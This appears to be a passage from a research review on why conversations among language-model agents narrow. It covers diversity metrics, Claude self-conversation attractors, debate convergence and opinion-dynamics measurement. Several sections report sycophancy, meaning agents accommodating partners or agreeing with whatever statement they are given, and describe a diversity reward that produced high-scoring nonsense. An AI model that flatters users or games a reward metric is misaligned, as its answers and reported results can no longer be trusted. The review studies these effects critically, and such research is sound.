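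The researchers also tested whether safety training was the cause, using Cydonia and Noromaid, two models that their providers advertise as uncensored. Both levelled off too. These models were trained further for role-play and creative writing, so they lack some restrictions but have had plenty of other training on how to respond. The result suggests that safety restrictions aren't necessary for the levelling off, but training as a conversation partner may still be. Chen and colleagues, who had agents propose research ideas, report that stronger and more highly aligned models add less and less diversity, although their individual ideas are better.

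Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever one is talking to, is another plausible cause. Kong and colleagues reduced it in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, using activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical values while it writes. They compared these values for answers that matched a user's views and answers that did not, then pushed the model away from matching answers. Its preference for matching answers fell by 58% on test questions, but displacement rose by only 0.022 and cross-run diversity by 0.010, and neither change was significant.

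With so few runs, the data are still compatible with an increase in displacement of about 0.08. That is more than half of the same model's average of 0.144 under standard settings, so sycophancy could still play a considerable part. Steering also did more than remove flattery. When asked whether 2 + 2 = 4, the steered model replied, "No, I don't have the ability to disagree or disagree with a mathematical statement."

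In another experiment with Llama 3 8B, a program compared each candidate word, in context, with up to six recent messages and penalized candidates that would make the new message resemble them. Vocabulary grew faster, but average displacement fell from 0.144 to 0.110 and cross-run diversity fell from 0.214 to 0.108. The penalty covered only the three preceding rounds, so agents could return to anything older without penalty.

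### Training for diversity

The most direct attempt rewarded a model for moving away from what it and the others had already written. At each step, Qwen-7B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote six candidate messages. The training program scored each one with a formula that, leaving out a tiny constant, was:

reward = 0.7 ln(1 − s_recent) + 0.3 ln(1 − s_early)

Here s_recent is the candidate's similarity in meaning to the last two rounds and to what the other agents were writing, and s_early is its similarity to the first three rounds. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 on both measures scores −2.30, and one with 0.5 on both scores −0.69. The program then adjusted the model to make high-scoring messages more likely. The reward did not require messages to make sense, and only a separate penalty for diverging from the original model favoured ordinary language.

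Training improved displacement by 0.403 and cross-run diversity by 0.259, both highly significant, but the transcripts contain nonsense. One run kept repeating "next" and its Chinese equivalent among unrelated words and bits of code, while another kept returning to "mathematical". Each run had its own set of tokens, so the embedding model represented the runs as far apart in meaning. Vocabulary soon stopped growing in the trained runs, whereas it kept growing in the untrained ones.

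Most of the rise in displacement came from one early jump. When Kong and colleagues measured distance from the second window instead of the first, so that the starting point came after the language had broken down, the rise shrank to 0.094 and was no longer significant.

Incoherent text can therefore score as very diverse or barely diverse. At a temperature of 2, incoherent text usually lowered the distance between runs, probably because every run contained the same kind of mixture. After training, it raised the distance because every run repeated something different. Anyone who reports a gain in semantic diversity should also check that the text is readable. In this experiment, even the vocabulary count would have shown that something was wrong.

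### One agent is enough

To test whether conversation causes the levelling off, the researchers ran single agents for 200 rounds, keeping the memory but removing references to other agents from the prompt. Displacement still levelled off, so the effect does not require a partner. It did not differ significantly from the three-agent runs in any of the four models.

Single agents also had a small vocabulary, and vocabulary grew with group size. Kong and colleagues conclude that a monologue's narrowness is obvious, while a conversation among several agents can seem varied to a careless reader. But the groups also wrote far more. Three agents produced about seven messages per round, including reactions, whereas a single agent received no reactions. More text contains more different words, so a comparison by round can't show whether interaction made the agents' language richer.

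Adding agents or changing the model may still affect other kinds of narrowing. The single-agent runs show only that a model repeatedly fed its own output can settle down without outside influence.

### Rare words and copying

Kong and colleagues propose that each message makes the next one more like what came before. In their account, common wording fills the agents' context and so becomes more likely to appear again, while rare wording drops out. In their compression test, a run's own history helped predict its later text more than other histories did, which supports the first half of this account, that common wording recurs.

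For the second half, they made two lists from the first 40 rounds of each run, one of the most common words and one of the rarest, each making up a tenth of the text. A word counted as surviving until its last appearance. In the final ten rounds of a 200-round run, 92.2% of the common words survived but only 17.4% of the rare ones.

Rare words would seem to disappear on this measure even if nothing had changed. A word that appears on average once in 40 rounds has a 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, chance of appearing in any given ten rounds, so a final figure of 17.4% is unsurprising. The rare words did disappear sooner than this calculation implies, since half of them made their last appearance before the middle of the run. That could be a real loss, or the agents might never have used many of these words twice anyway. Shuffling the rounds and repeating the count would help distinguish these explanations.

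Old rare words can also disappear while new ones keep entering the conversation. If the topic moves from trams to bakeries, words about trams stop appearing and words about bakeries start to appear. The total vocabulary kept growing in these runs, so new words must have replaced some of the old ones.

The researchers then looked for copying inside a model. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Some of them, called induction heads, match the current word to an earlier occurrence and make the word that followed it more likely. If "vision" has usually followed "shared" in a conversation, an induction head raises the probability of "vision" the next time "shared" appears.

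The researchers fed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 cases in which a word had usually been followed by one continuation but sometimes by others. The four strongest induction heads gave the usual continuation 21.4% of their attention, compared with 12.9% for the alternatives. On average, the model assigned the usual continuation about 50 times the probability of the alternatives (e^3.92), and it ranked the usual continuation first in 61.1% of cases. Attention to usual continuations increased somewhat over the course of the transcripts (p = 0.038).

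These heads were therefore active in the conversations and did what induction heads normally do. This does not show that they caused the levelling off. The model may prefer the usual continuations even without copying, and the trend over time is weak and comes from one small model. A stronger test would switch the heads off, let the agents talk again and check whether the conversation ranges more widely. Copying word sequences could also explain repeated phrases more easily than repeated subjects, since agents can return to a subject in new words.

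### Theorems used as analogies

The first version of the study described its findings as consistent with predictions from information theory. The latest version calls the same theorems "motivating analogies", because the experiments do not establish the theorems' assumptions. The change is justified, and it matters for anyone who cites the study as proof that closed groups of agents must run out of ideas.

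One of the theorems is the data processing inequality. If each state of a system depends only on the previous state, then

I(S₀; Sₜ) ≤ I(S₀; Sₜ₋₁)

where I is the amount of information that two states give about each other. A later state can't contain more information about the start than an earlier one did. This sets no speed for the loss, and it allows for no loss at all. It also concerns how much one can infer about the start, and not how many subjects the system covers. A shuffled pack of cards gives no information about its original order but still contains 52 different cards.

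Another result limits the complexity of a deterministic program's output after t steps to roughly the complexity of the program and its starting input, plus log t. At a temperature of 0.9, a language model makes a random choice at almost every word, which adds complexity that the limit doesn't cover. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out new ideas, though random choices don't guarantee good ones, as the runs at a temperature of 2 show.

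A third idea is that some random processes approach a stable distribution at an exponential rate. The researchers used this as a forecast. They fitted the curve

D(t) = d (1 − e^(−γ(t − 1)))

to the displacement in the first 50 rounds of each run, where d is the level at which the curve flattens and γ is how fast it gets there. They then extended it to rounds 951 to 1,000. The average error was 0.060, and the predicted and actual levels had a correlation of 0.69. The beginning of a run thus contains useful information about its end. But many curves that flatten would fit such data, and the researchers don't compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as the average over rounds 41 to 50. All three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra ended further from their start than the curve predicted, by 0.10 on average. Three runs are too few to tell whether this model keeps moving for longer than the others.

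### Whether "collapse" is the right word

The long runs were already narrow in their first 100 rounds and became narrower, so "collapse", which suggests that a conversation started broad, overstates the change. The Vendi Score fell by about 3%. The topic model showed a larger decline, but from only 2.4 topics. Displacement can't show whether a conversation narrowed, because it starts at zero and rises, and it can level off even while the agents keep changing the subject.

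The prompt probably contributed to the narrow start, because it gave the agents no task, no information about the world and nothing to disagree about. Three people made to talk in an empty room for 1,000 rounds might also end up discussing how to communicate. In Ko and Geiping's debates, by contrast, each agent had a statement to support or oppose, so it had reasons to give or leave out.

Conversations also narrow when agents have a task, but in other ways. In Parfenova and colleagues' experiment, groups of agents had to agree on a label for each comment, and their wording and meaning converged together. Chen and colleagues found that when agents discussed research topics, authority among them suppressed the diversity of their ideas. Neither team repeated Kong and colleagues' topic-free runs or found a vocabulary that kept growing while meaning stayed in place.

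The conversations about the six AskReddit questions come closest to testing whether agents run out of things to say, because a reader could list the different answers people and models gave. The researchers scored these texts only by their words and embeddings. The scores show that people covered a wider range, but not how many answers the models missed or whether the models stopped finding new ones.

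## Conversations whose wording narrows while their topics keep moving

In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran, the agents' wording became less varied and more repetitive, while their messages moved further and further from the opening topic. Differences in what each team measured explain most of the apparent conflict with the 1,000-round conversations, in which vocabulary kept growing while meaning changed little. The debates are also better evidence about arguments, because the agents had a topic to dispute.

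### Forty messages about zoos or the death penalty

The 20 topics included zoos, school uniforms, the death penalty, tuition-free college and Pokémon Go. Each agent's instructions stated that it "intrinsically" believed the case for or against, and listed reasons from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on public controversies. Each debate opened with a neutral remark that mentioned both sides. A turn in Ko and Geiping's debates seems to contain one message from each agent, because they compare the two agents' messages within a turn, so a 20-turn debate would have about 40 messages.

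Word entropy per turn fell steadily over the debates, and consecutive turns shared more wording, as measured by ROUGE-L. That score levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron (an Nvidia model), but rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Cosine similarity between messages stayed flat or fell in several cases, and the distance from the opening remark kept growing. Ko and Geiping conclude that the agents reused words while continuing to express different content.

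That conclusion is doubtful for the most repetitive models. Two messages that share three quarters of their words in the same order usually have similar embeddings, so a flat curve may only mean that similarity was already high. Messages can also move further from the opening without becoming more varied. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite's messages repeatedly called GPT-4o mini's thoughtfulness and dedication "truly inspiring", and GPT-4o mini's replies repeatedly included thanks for an "enriching exchange". The messages were no longer about school uniforms, but the compliments contained no new reasons.

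The kinds of moves the agents made give some indication of how common this was. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, divide each message among eight kinds of move. The table gives the average shares of four of these kinds in the first three turns and the last three.

| Model | New evidence against the partner | Rebuttal | Comments on the conversation | Social remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
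| GPT-4o mini | 11.6% → 0.5% | 18.4% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 2.8% | 1.5% → 50.6% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 14.3% → 1.3% | 25.9% → 7.0% | 1.6% → 4.8% | 2.5% → 43.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 18.9% → 0.3% | 27.1% → 3.3% | 6.5% → 47.6% | 2.4% → 27.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 18.7% → 0.8% | 27.2% → 3.0% | 2.1% → 14.9% | 1.3% → 22.8% |
| Nemotron | 10.8% → 0.9% | 7.3% → 1.7% | 3.5% → 12.0% | 1.6% → 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24.2% → 8.4% | 25.5% → 15.6% | 2.2% → 7.3% | 3.3% → 10.8% |

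By the end, five of the six models had almost stopped offering new evidence against their partner, and about three quarters of what Claude Haiku wrote was social or about the conversation itself. Elaboration of earlier points, which made up 38% of GPT-4o mini's last moves and 44% of Grok's, may still have included some new reasons. The shares of each type of move don't show how many different arguments a debate contained, since the agents may have given all their reasons at the start. But they are better evidence than entropy or displacement that late messages added few objections.

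### Why the two large studies seem to disagree

The two studies measured vocabulary differently. Ko and Geiping calculated the entropy of each turn separately, while Kong and colleagues counted all the different words that had appeared so far. The first measure can fall while the second rises in the same conversation. Suppose that three successive turns contain 100, 50 and 25 different words, each used once, and that 10 words in the second turn and 5 in the third are new. Entropy falls from 6.6 to 5.6 to 4.6 bits, while cumulative vocabulary rises from 100 to 110 to 115 words.

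In Kong and colleagues' own figures, the rate of new words fell to about a seventh of its early level, which is consistent with the results from the debates. Some of the fall in entropy may come from shorter messages, such as "Stillness shared" and "Here.", which Claude Opus wrote at the end of one debate. Ko and Geiping describe no correction for length.

The two studies' measurements of meaning differ mainly in timescale. A ten-round window in the 1,000-round conversations held about 69 messages, so an entire debate would fit inside the first window, which Kong and colleagues used as the baseline for measuring displacement. Kong and colleagues therefore could not detect movement within the first 40 messages, and Ko and Geiping could not detect whether the movement later stopped. Displacement that rises and then levels off after several hundred messages would fit both results.

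| | Ko and Geiping | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | About 40 messages | About 6,900 messages |
| Instructions | A topic and opposing sides | No topic or task |
| Wording | Entropy per turn falls, and overlap between turns rises | Total vocabulary rises |
| Distance from the start | Single messages keep moving away | Ten-round windows move away, then level off |

The conversations also start differently. Some agents begin with zoos and end with compliments, whereas Kong and colleagues' agents started without a topic, and some of them spent hundreds of rounds on feedback, engagement and shared context. Both kinds of conversation may therefore end in similar talk about the interaction itself, although the displacement is large in the first and small in the second.

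Similarity between neighbouring messages can't show whether a conversation has moved to a new subject or returned to an old one. The definitions fully resolve the contradiction about vocabulary. They offer a plausible but unproven explanation for the contradiction about meaning, because the studies also used different models, prompts and embeddings. Continuing the debates for 1,000 rounds and calculating both sets of measures from the same transcripts would test that explanation.

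### Endings typical of a model

Ko and Geiping's main question was whether conversations have attractors, regions of behaviour that they repeatedly settle into from different starts. They took the last messages of each self-play debate and removed the effect of the topic by subtracting an average:

x = e − average embedding of all messages on the same topic

They then compared each model's endings with those of the model whose endings were closest. The basin separation of model A is:

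S(A) = average |a − b|² / W(A)

Here a is an ending from model A, b is an ending from its closest rival B, and the average is over all such pairs. W(A) is the average squared distance between A's endings and their centre. Every model scored above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence that each has its own region.

But no model can score below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points is always

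average |a − b|² = W(A) + W(B) + D²

where D is the distance between the two centres. Dividing by W(A) gives 1 plus something that can't be negative. Two models with exactly the same range of endings would score 2. A fairer comparison is the score that each model would get if its centre coincided with its rival's, which is 1 + W(B)/W(A).

| Model | Separation | Separation if the centres coincided |
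|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.52 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 1.84 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.19 |

With 20 endings per model, chance differences between centres would add only about 0.1 to the right-hand column, so all eight models have typical endings. But the regions these endings occupy are broad. Grok's endings lay about 0.56 from their centre, which was only about 0.32 from Gemini's. Ko and Geiping found the same pattern when they gave the agents no sides to defend, repeated some debates with different random seeds, or used another embedding model.

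They also conclude that endings depend more on the model than on the topic. Subtracting each topic's average embedding makes this comparison unfair, because it removes most of what messages on one topic share. It can even make generic endings look varied. Suppose the average embedding is (4, 0) for zoos and (0, 4) for school uniforms. A model that ends both debates with the same farewell, at (2, 2), gets (−2, 2) and (2, −2) after the subtraction, which are 5.7 apart. A model that stays on each subject and writes in one style, at (5, 1) and (1, 5), gets (1, 1) both times, so its endings look identical.

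This matters for a result that looks like growing diversity. From the first turn to the last, the spread of self-play messages across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but grew by 31% to 158% for the other five models. It grew most for Claude Opus, whose late messages included "Here." Some of these five models may have been ending different debates in increasingly similar ways. Recalculating the spread without the subtraction would show whether they were.

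### How far two models move towards each other

For mixed-play, Ko and Geiping asked whether two models ended closer together than they did in self-play. If s is a model's self-play ending on a topic and m its ending with the other model, pair contraction is:

C = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

A contraction of 100% means the two endings coincide, and 0% means they are as far apart as in self-play. Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings, ranging from −1.3% for Grok and Gemini Flash to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. This average comes from measuring each topic separately. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endings over all topics first, it rose to 44.0%.

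Partnerward pull measures how far one model moved along the line towards the other's self-play ending:

pull of A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A pull of 0 means the model has not moved along this line, and a pull of 1 means it has moved as far as its partner's usual ending. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 pairings, with GPT-4o mini, so its average may not hold for other partners.

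That pairing shows how the two measures fit together. Place GPT-4o mini's self-play ending at 0 on the line and GPT-4.1 nano's at 1. With a pull of 0.665, GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.335. Its pull exceeded GPT-4o mini's by 0.364, so GPT-4o mini moved to 0.301. Along the line, they were only 0.034 apart. Yet a contraction of 68.0% means that 0.32 of the original distance remained, so nearly all of that remaining distance must lie in directions other than the line. (These are averages over topics, so the arithmetic is approximate.)

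The pull can also be large without any influence. Suppose that two models have the same typical ending and that their actual endings scatter around it at random. A's self-play ending is then one chance result, and the line from it to B's ending leads partly back towards the typical one. Another run of A would on average land some way along that line, even if B had played no part in it. The expected pull is about

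σ_A² / (D² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

where σ² is the variance of a model's endings between runs and D is the distance between the two typical endings. If D is 0 and both models vary equally, the pull is 0.5. The movement away from the line is then about 0.87 of the distance between the self-play endings, and the contraction is about 0. Grok's averages were 0.517 and 0.888, and the contraction in its six pairings lay between −1.3% and 11.7%. Its movement towards its partners is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

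Contraction doesn't have this problem, but some of the gap may come from a difference in subject, as with artificial pairs of speakers. The two mixed-play endings come from the same conversation, whereas the two self-play endings come from separate conversations that may have gone in different directions.

The evidence that Claude Haiku influenced its partners is stronger. Haiku was pulled less than each of its five partners, though the difference was not clear for Qwen. Random variation would tend to make the more variable model move further, but Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini moved further than Haiku even though their endings varied less. Models paired with Haiku also commented on the conversation more often than in self-play, by an average of 15 percentage points. When Haiku asked in a debate about phones whether the agents had really tested their consensus, Gemini Flash Lite called this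 "a critical metacognitive insight". Some of the increase came from direct answers to Haiku's questions, so it doesn't show that the partners would keep the habit in a later conversation.

### Positions that soften and positions that hold

After every turn, each agent rated its agreement with six statements on its topic from 1 to 5. The statements on tuition-free college included "Everyone deserves the opportunity to get a college education", two claims about costs and wasted money, and a direct statement of support. When no sides were assigned, the models' ratings settled at different levels, with Grok's on the supportive side and Claude Haiku's somewhat below the midpoint of 3.

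When agents were assigned sides in mixed-play, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards the middle from both directions. GPT agents that started as opponents sometimes became supporters. Grok held a strong position throughout, but the messages it wrote as supporter and as opponent came to resemble each other in embedding space. Like the sentences about air pollution that differ only by "not", these messages could have similar embeddings and still take opposite sides. Someone who saw only the embeddings might have concluded that Grok's two roles had reached agreement.

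Because the instruction to believe one side stayed in the agent's prompt, a stable position does not show that the agent had better reasons. A move to the middle does not show that arguments had disappeared, either. Suppose a supporter of free college comes to accept that it would cost taxpayers billions, but still believes it would reduce debt. If agreement with opposing statements is scored as low support, as is usual in such questionnaires, the agent's average moves towards 3, which is also what an agent with no opinion on anything would score. Reporting the six answers separately would distinguish an agent that accepts reasons on both sides from one that has stopped taking a position.

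### Claude in conversation with itself

Interest in attractors grew after May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. According to Ko and Geiping's summary of it, in more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model, the copies discussed philosophy, then thanked each other, and finally exchanged symbols, using a tiny vocabulary. A researcher who set up such experiments recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that the conversations turned almost immediately to consciousness, then to "spirals of gratitude" and a state of spiritual bliss. A transcript in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* contains little more than praying-hands emoji, "Namaste" and stage directions such as "Perfect stillness".

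Conversations between later models ended differently. Anthropic repeated the test with seven models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's summary of that card, each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, with variously worded instructions to act freely. The table shows the approximate figures from that summary.

| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
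|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
| Opus 4 | Consciousness, 35% | – |
| Opus 4.1 | – | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Single emoji, 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | Performativity, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to stop, 55% |

No conversations ended in spiritual bliss from version 4.5 onwards. The 35% for Opus 4 does not necessarily contradict the earlier figure of more than 90%, because the first is the share of conversations about a single topic and the second is the share that followed a sequence of phases. The difference suggests that the result depends on the instructions or on how researchers classify the conversations.

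Any word count would detect the endings in which messages shrink to single emoji. Mythos Preview's circular conversations stayed coherent, and the copies often wrote something together, such as a sonnet on recursion. But they could vary their wording while repeating the same point about not being able to finish, and only a measure that recognises when a point is repeated in new words would detect that.

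It is less certain whether these regions are attractors in the strict mathematical sense, meaning that a system near one returns to it after a small disturbance. Ko and Geiping, who call the regions "attractor-like", started debates from many topics but did not disturb them later. Kong and colleagues added unrelated text every 30 rounds and found no clear lasting effect on meaning, but they did this in only one model.

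### Other models and competing explanations

Ko and Geiping also cite experiments that A. Bricknell posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, which mapped such states across several model families. Conversations between copies of DeepSeek-V3 fell into distinct clusters, and the cluster a conversation would reach could be predicted from its opening. A model can therefore have more than one typical ending, and researchers who always use the same opening may find only one of them.

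Ko and Geiping credit the writer Scott Alexander with one explanation, that conversation amplifies small biases. Each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth or interest in philosophy. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as warm as the first message. This accounts for the gradual escalation in the Claude transcripts. But Kong and colleagues' single agents also settled down, so a partner may not be necessary for the process, though it may speed it up or steer it.

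Another explanation, proposed by Kong and colleagues, is that repeated text makes further repetition more likely. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which a model repeatedly paraphrased a text and ended up alternating between two versions. But this mechanism doesn't explain why one model arrives at spiritual themes and another at doubts about whether it can stop talking.

Another possibility is that training gives models only a vague idea of the assistant they are supposed to be. When a user is present, their requests supply the subject, but without one the model may fall back on whatever training associated most strongly with that character, including questions about the nature of AI. Research that Ko and Geiping describe found that models drift away from their usual character especially in conversations about themselves. If so, a set task should reduce the effect, but even in debates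 with assigned positions, nearly half of Claude Haiku's late moves were comments on the conversation.

These explanations can all be partly right. All the Claude models predict text from context, but their typical endings changed within about a year, from spiritual bliss to emoji to circular talk. Prediction from context may explain why conversations settle, but differences in training probably have more influence on what they settle into. One could test this by running the same self-conversations with versions of one model saved at different stages of its training. If the usual topic changed between versions while the tendency to repeat stayed the same, the two would have separate causes.

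## Measuring how far positions converge

Agents can change their wording and subject without changing their positions, so researchers have to measure positions separately. They need to identify each agent's stance at a given moment, then summarise the stances of the whole group. Mistakes in either step can make agents seem to agree when they don't, or to disagree when they have nothing more to add.

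### Entropy ignores the order of a scale

Stance entropy is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, of the agents' stances at one moment, where p is the share of agents that hold each stance. Suppose ten agents rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars" on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If two agents choose each rating, every share is 0.2 and the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If eight agents later move to 0 (neutral), while one still agrees and one still disagrees, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.92 bits.

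Entropy depends only on the share of agents holding each stance, so it ignores how far apart the stances are. A group of five strong opponents and five strong supporters has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a group of five neutral agents and five who slightly agree. The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is larger for the first group.

| Positions of ten agents | Stance entropy (bits) | Standard deviation |
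|---|---|---|
| Two at each point | 2.32 | 1.41 |
| One at −1, eight at 0, one at +1 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Five at −2, five at +2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Five at 0, five at +1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Five at −1, five at +2 | 1 | 1.50 |

The last row shows that the standard deviation can't replace entropy. The group there has split into two camps, but its standard deviation is close to that of the evenly spread group in the first row. Both measures are zero for any unanimous group, so one also needs the mean to tell whether the group supports or opposes the closure.

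Entropy can even rise while positions converge, so measuring entropy alone can make convergence look like growing diversity. Suppose half of a large group starts at each end of a seven-point scale, and agents move toward the middle one point at a time. If they are at some moment spread evenly over all seven points, the entropy has risen from 1 to 2.81 bits, while the standard deviation has fallen from 3 to 2.

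### Small groups and short scales

With two agents, stance entropy is 0 bits if they give the same rating and 1 bit if they give different ratings. It stays at 1 bit when two debaters move from −2 and +2 to 0 and +1. The difference between their ratings falls from 4 to 1, so it is more informative for pairs like those in Ko and Geiping's debates.

Small groups also tend to have lower entropy by chance. If every agent picked one of five points at random, three agents would have 1.20 bits on average, ten would have 1.98, and 140 would have about 2.30. Entropies are therefore not directly comparable between groups of different sizes. In a group of three, a single agent that changes its answer can lower the entropy from 1.58 to 0.92 bits, so one unusual reply can be mistaken for a trend.

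Scales with few options can miss changes in an agent's position. Wan and colleagues recorded yes-or-no positions, so an agent whose support went from strong to hesitant still counts as a yes. In Cisneros-Velarde (2025), *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, models decided how much funding an item should get, starting from full, partial or no funding. Counting only these three categories would make an agent that wanted to pay a tenth of the cost appear to agree with one that wanted to pay nine tenths.

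### Asking, judging and classifying

The most direct way to learn an agent's stance is to ask it, as Ko and Geiping did with a questionnaire after every turn. But if the question and answer stay in the agent's context, they can influence what it writes next. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by removing the question before the discussion continues. Another language model can also judge the agent's position from its messages, or a text classifier can assign each message to a category, such as "for" or "against". These two methods overlap, but a judge usually gets written criteria and some of the surrounding debate, while a classifier labels one text at a time.

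Assigned roles affect all three methods, because an agent told to support the closure will tend to support it in both its answers and its messages. One could estimate the effect by asking the same question of a copy of the agent that has the same transcript but no assigned role. Agents don't always adopt their assigned opinions, so the first measurement should come before the first turn.

Politeness causes different errors depending on how positions are measured. Suppose an agent that opposes closing the centre to cars writes, "Thank you for this thoughtful point about clean air. I still worry about the shops." If asked for its view, the agent may report a milder one than it has been defending, because it tends to accommodate its partner. A judge may mistake the thanks for a concession. A classifier that relies on tone may label the message as supporting the closure, and may label "It's a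 disgrace that cars still fill the centre" as opposing it. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) tracks opinions as sentiment, so some of the convergence it finds could be in tone rather than position.

Varying the partner's opinion helps to identify accommodation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests models with a user who is neutral, one who agrees and one who disagrees. The study treats a verdict that stays the same with all three as the model's own opinion, and one that changes to match the user's view as sycophancy.

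The wording of the question matters because models may tend to agree, or disagree, with whatever statement they receive. To check for this, one can ask about both a statement and its negation. If a₊ is the rating of the statement and a₋ the rating of its negation, then

stance = (a₊ − a₋) / 2

tilt = (a₊ + a₋) / 2

This assumes the two effects add up. An agent that answers +1 to both "The city should close its centre to cars" and "The city should not close its centre to cars" has a stance of 0 and a tilt of +1 towards agreeing. Someone who used only one of these statements would record the agent as a supporter or an opponent of the closure, depending on which statement they used.

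Judges and classifiers also need an exact statement to rate each position against. A proposal to close the city centre to cars only on Sundays supports "The city should restrict cars" but opposes "The city should close its centre to cars every day".

### Populations that agree with either statement

The wording of the statement under discussion had a large effect in an experiment by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), reported in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*. They had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced, because it has no scientific answer that models could have learned. Each agent's opinion of the statement ranged from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each interaction, one agent tried to persuade another. The second agent could accept,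 reject or ignore the argument, and its opinion changed by at most one point.

The researchers used two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and two statements, one that the ship is the same and one that it is different. The opinions started evenly spread, split between the extremes, or all on the disagreeing side, with 101 agents at 0.

From both the even and the split starts, both models' populations came to agree with whichever statement they received. In most of these runs, a majority ended at "agree", one point below the maximum. With neutral at 0, that is a rating of +2 for both statements, which gives a stance of 0 and a tilt of +2. Stance entropy would have fallen sharply from the even start with either statement, but the populations had not reached a consistent view about the ship.

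When the group started on the disagreeing side, Mistral agents still moved towards agreement, but Llama agents never came to agree with either statement. Many Llama agents moved only from strong to milder disagreement with the statement that the ship is the same, while the share that strongly disagreed with the statement that the ship is different grew. The tilt towards agreement therefore depends on the model and on where the group starts.

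The February 2025 preprint of the study named sycophancy as one of the agents' main characteristics. Six months later, the journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), rejected that explanation and argued that agents are more easily persuaded by opinions that favour the statement under discussion. The direction of the drift supports this. If agents had accepted all opinions equally often, upward and downward steps would have balanced out on average, and an evenly spread population would have gathered around the neutral point.

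But a bias in favour of the statement is still a form of agreeableness, in which the agents agree with the researchers' wording instead of with their partner. It also doesn't show that the agents found the arguments for the statement better. The journal version reports that logical fallacies helped to change opinions. In the preprint, when Mistral agents started at the extremes and discussed whether the ship is the same, 68% of their opinion changes followed a fallacious argument. This figure needs to be compared with the share of all arguments that were fallacious. If that share was also around 68%, the fallacies persuaded no better than other arguments.

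The stances in this experiment are also partly a product of its rules. An agent's recorded opinion changes because it accepts or rejects an argument, and nobody separately measures its view of the ship. If an agent accepts an argument out of courtesy, its recorded opinion still moves by a full point.

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), a later experiment, shows the effect of such rules more clearly. It placed agents in networks with five levels of homophily, the tendency to be linked to others with similar views, and ran each configuration ten times. Low homophily made convergence easier, while high homophily could preserve distinct opinions. However, two agents with the same opinion always keep it, whatever they write to each other, so a unanimous population can never diverge. At the highest level of homophily, agents should meet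 only members of their own camp. If the members of each camp all start with the same opinion, no opinion can change, and the camps will continue to disagree.

### Agents that drift towards scientific consensus

An earlier paper, *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), tested whether agents could maintain beliefs that contradict established facts. The ten GPT-3.5 agents had different biographies and opinions spread evenly from −2 to +2, as in the first row of the table above. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and described its own current belief. A classifier turned this description into a number.

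All 15 topics were questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is real, whether astronauts landed on the moon and whether fire is hot. For each topic, the researchers ran one discussion about a true statement and one about a false statement. In some runs, they told agents to favour information that supported their beliefs (weak confirmation bias) or to dismiss all contradictory information (strong confirmation bias). The table shows the average final opinions of agents that kept a full record of their experiences. The last two columns show stance and tilt, calculated from these averages.

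| Confirmation bias | Mean, true statement | Mean, false statement | Standard deviations (true, false) | Lean towards the truth | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.52 | −1.33 | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Weak | +0.56 | −0.96 | 0.95, 0.87 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Strong | −0.10 | −0.90 | 1.52, 1.24 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

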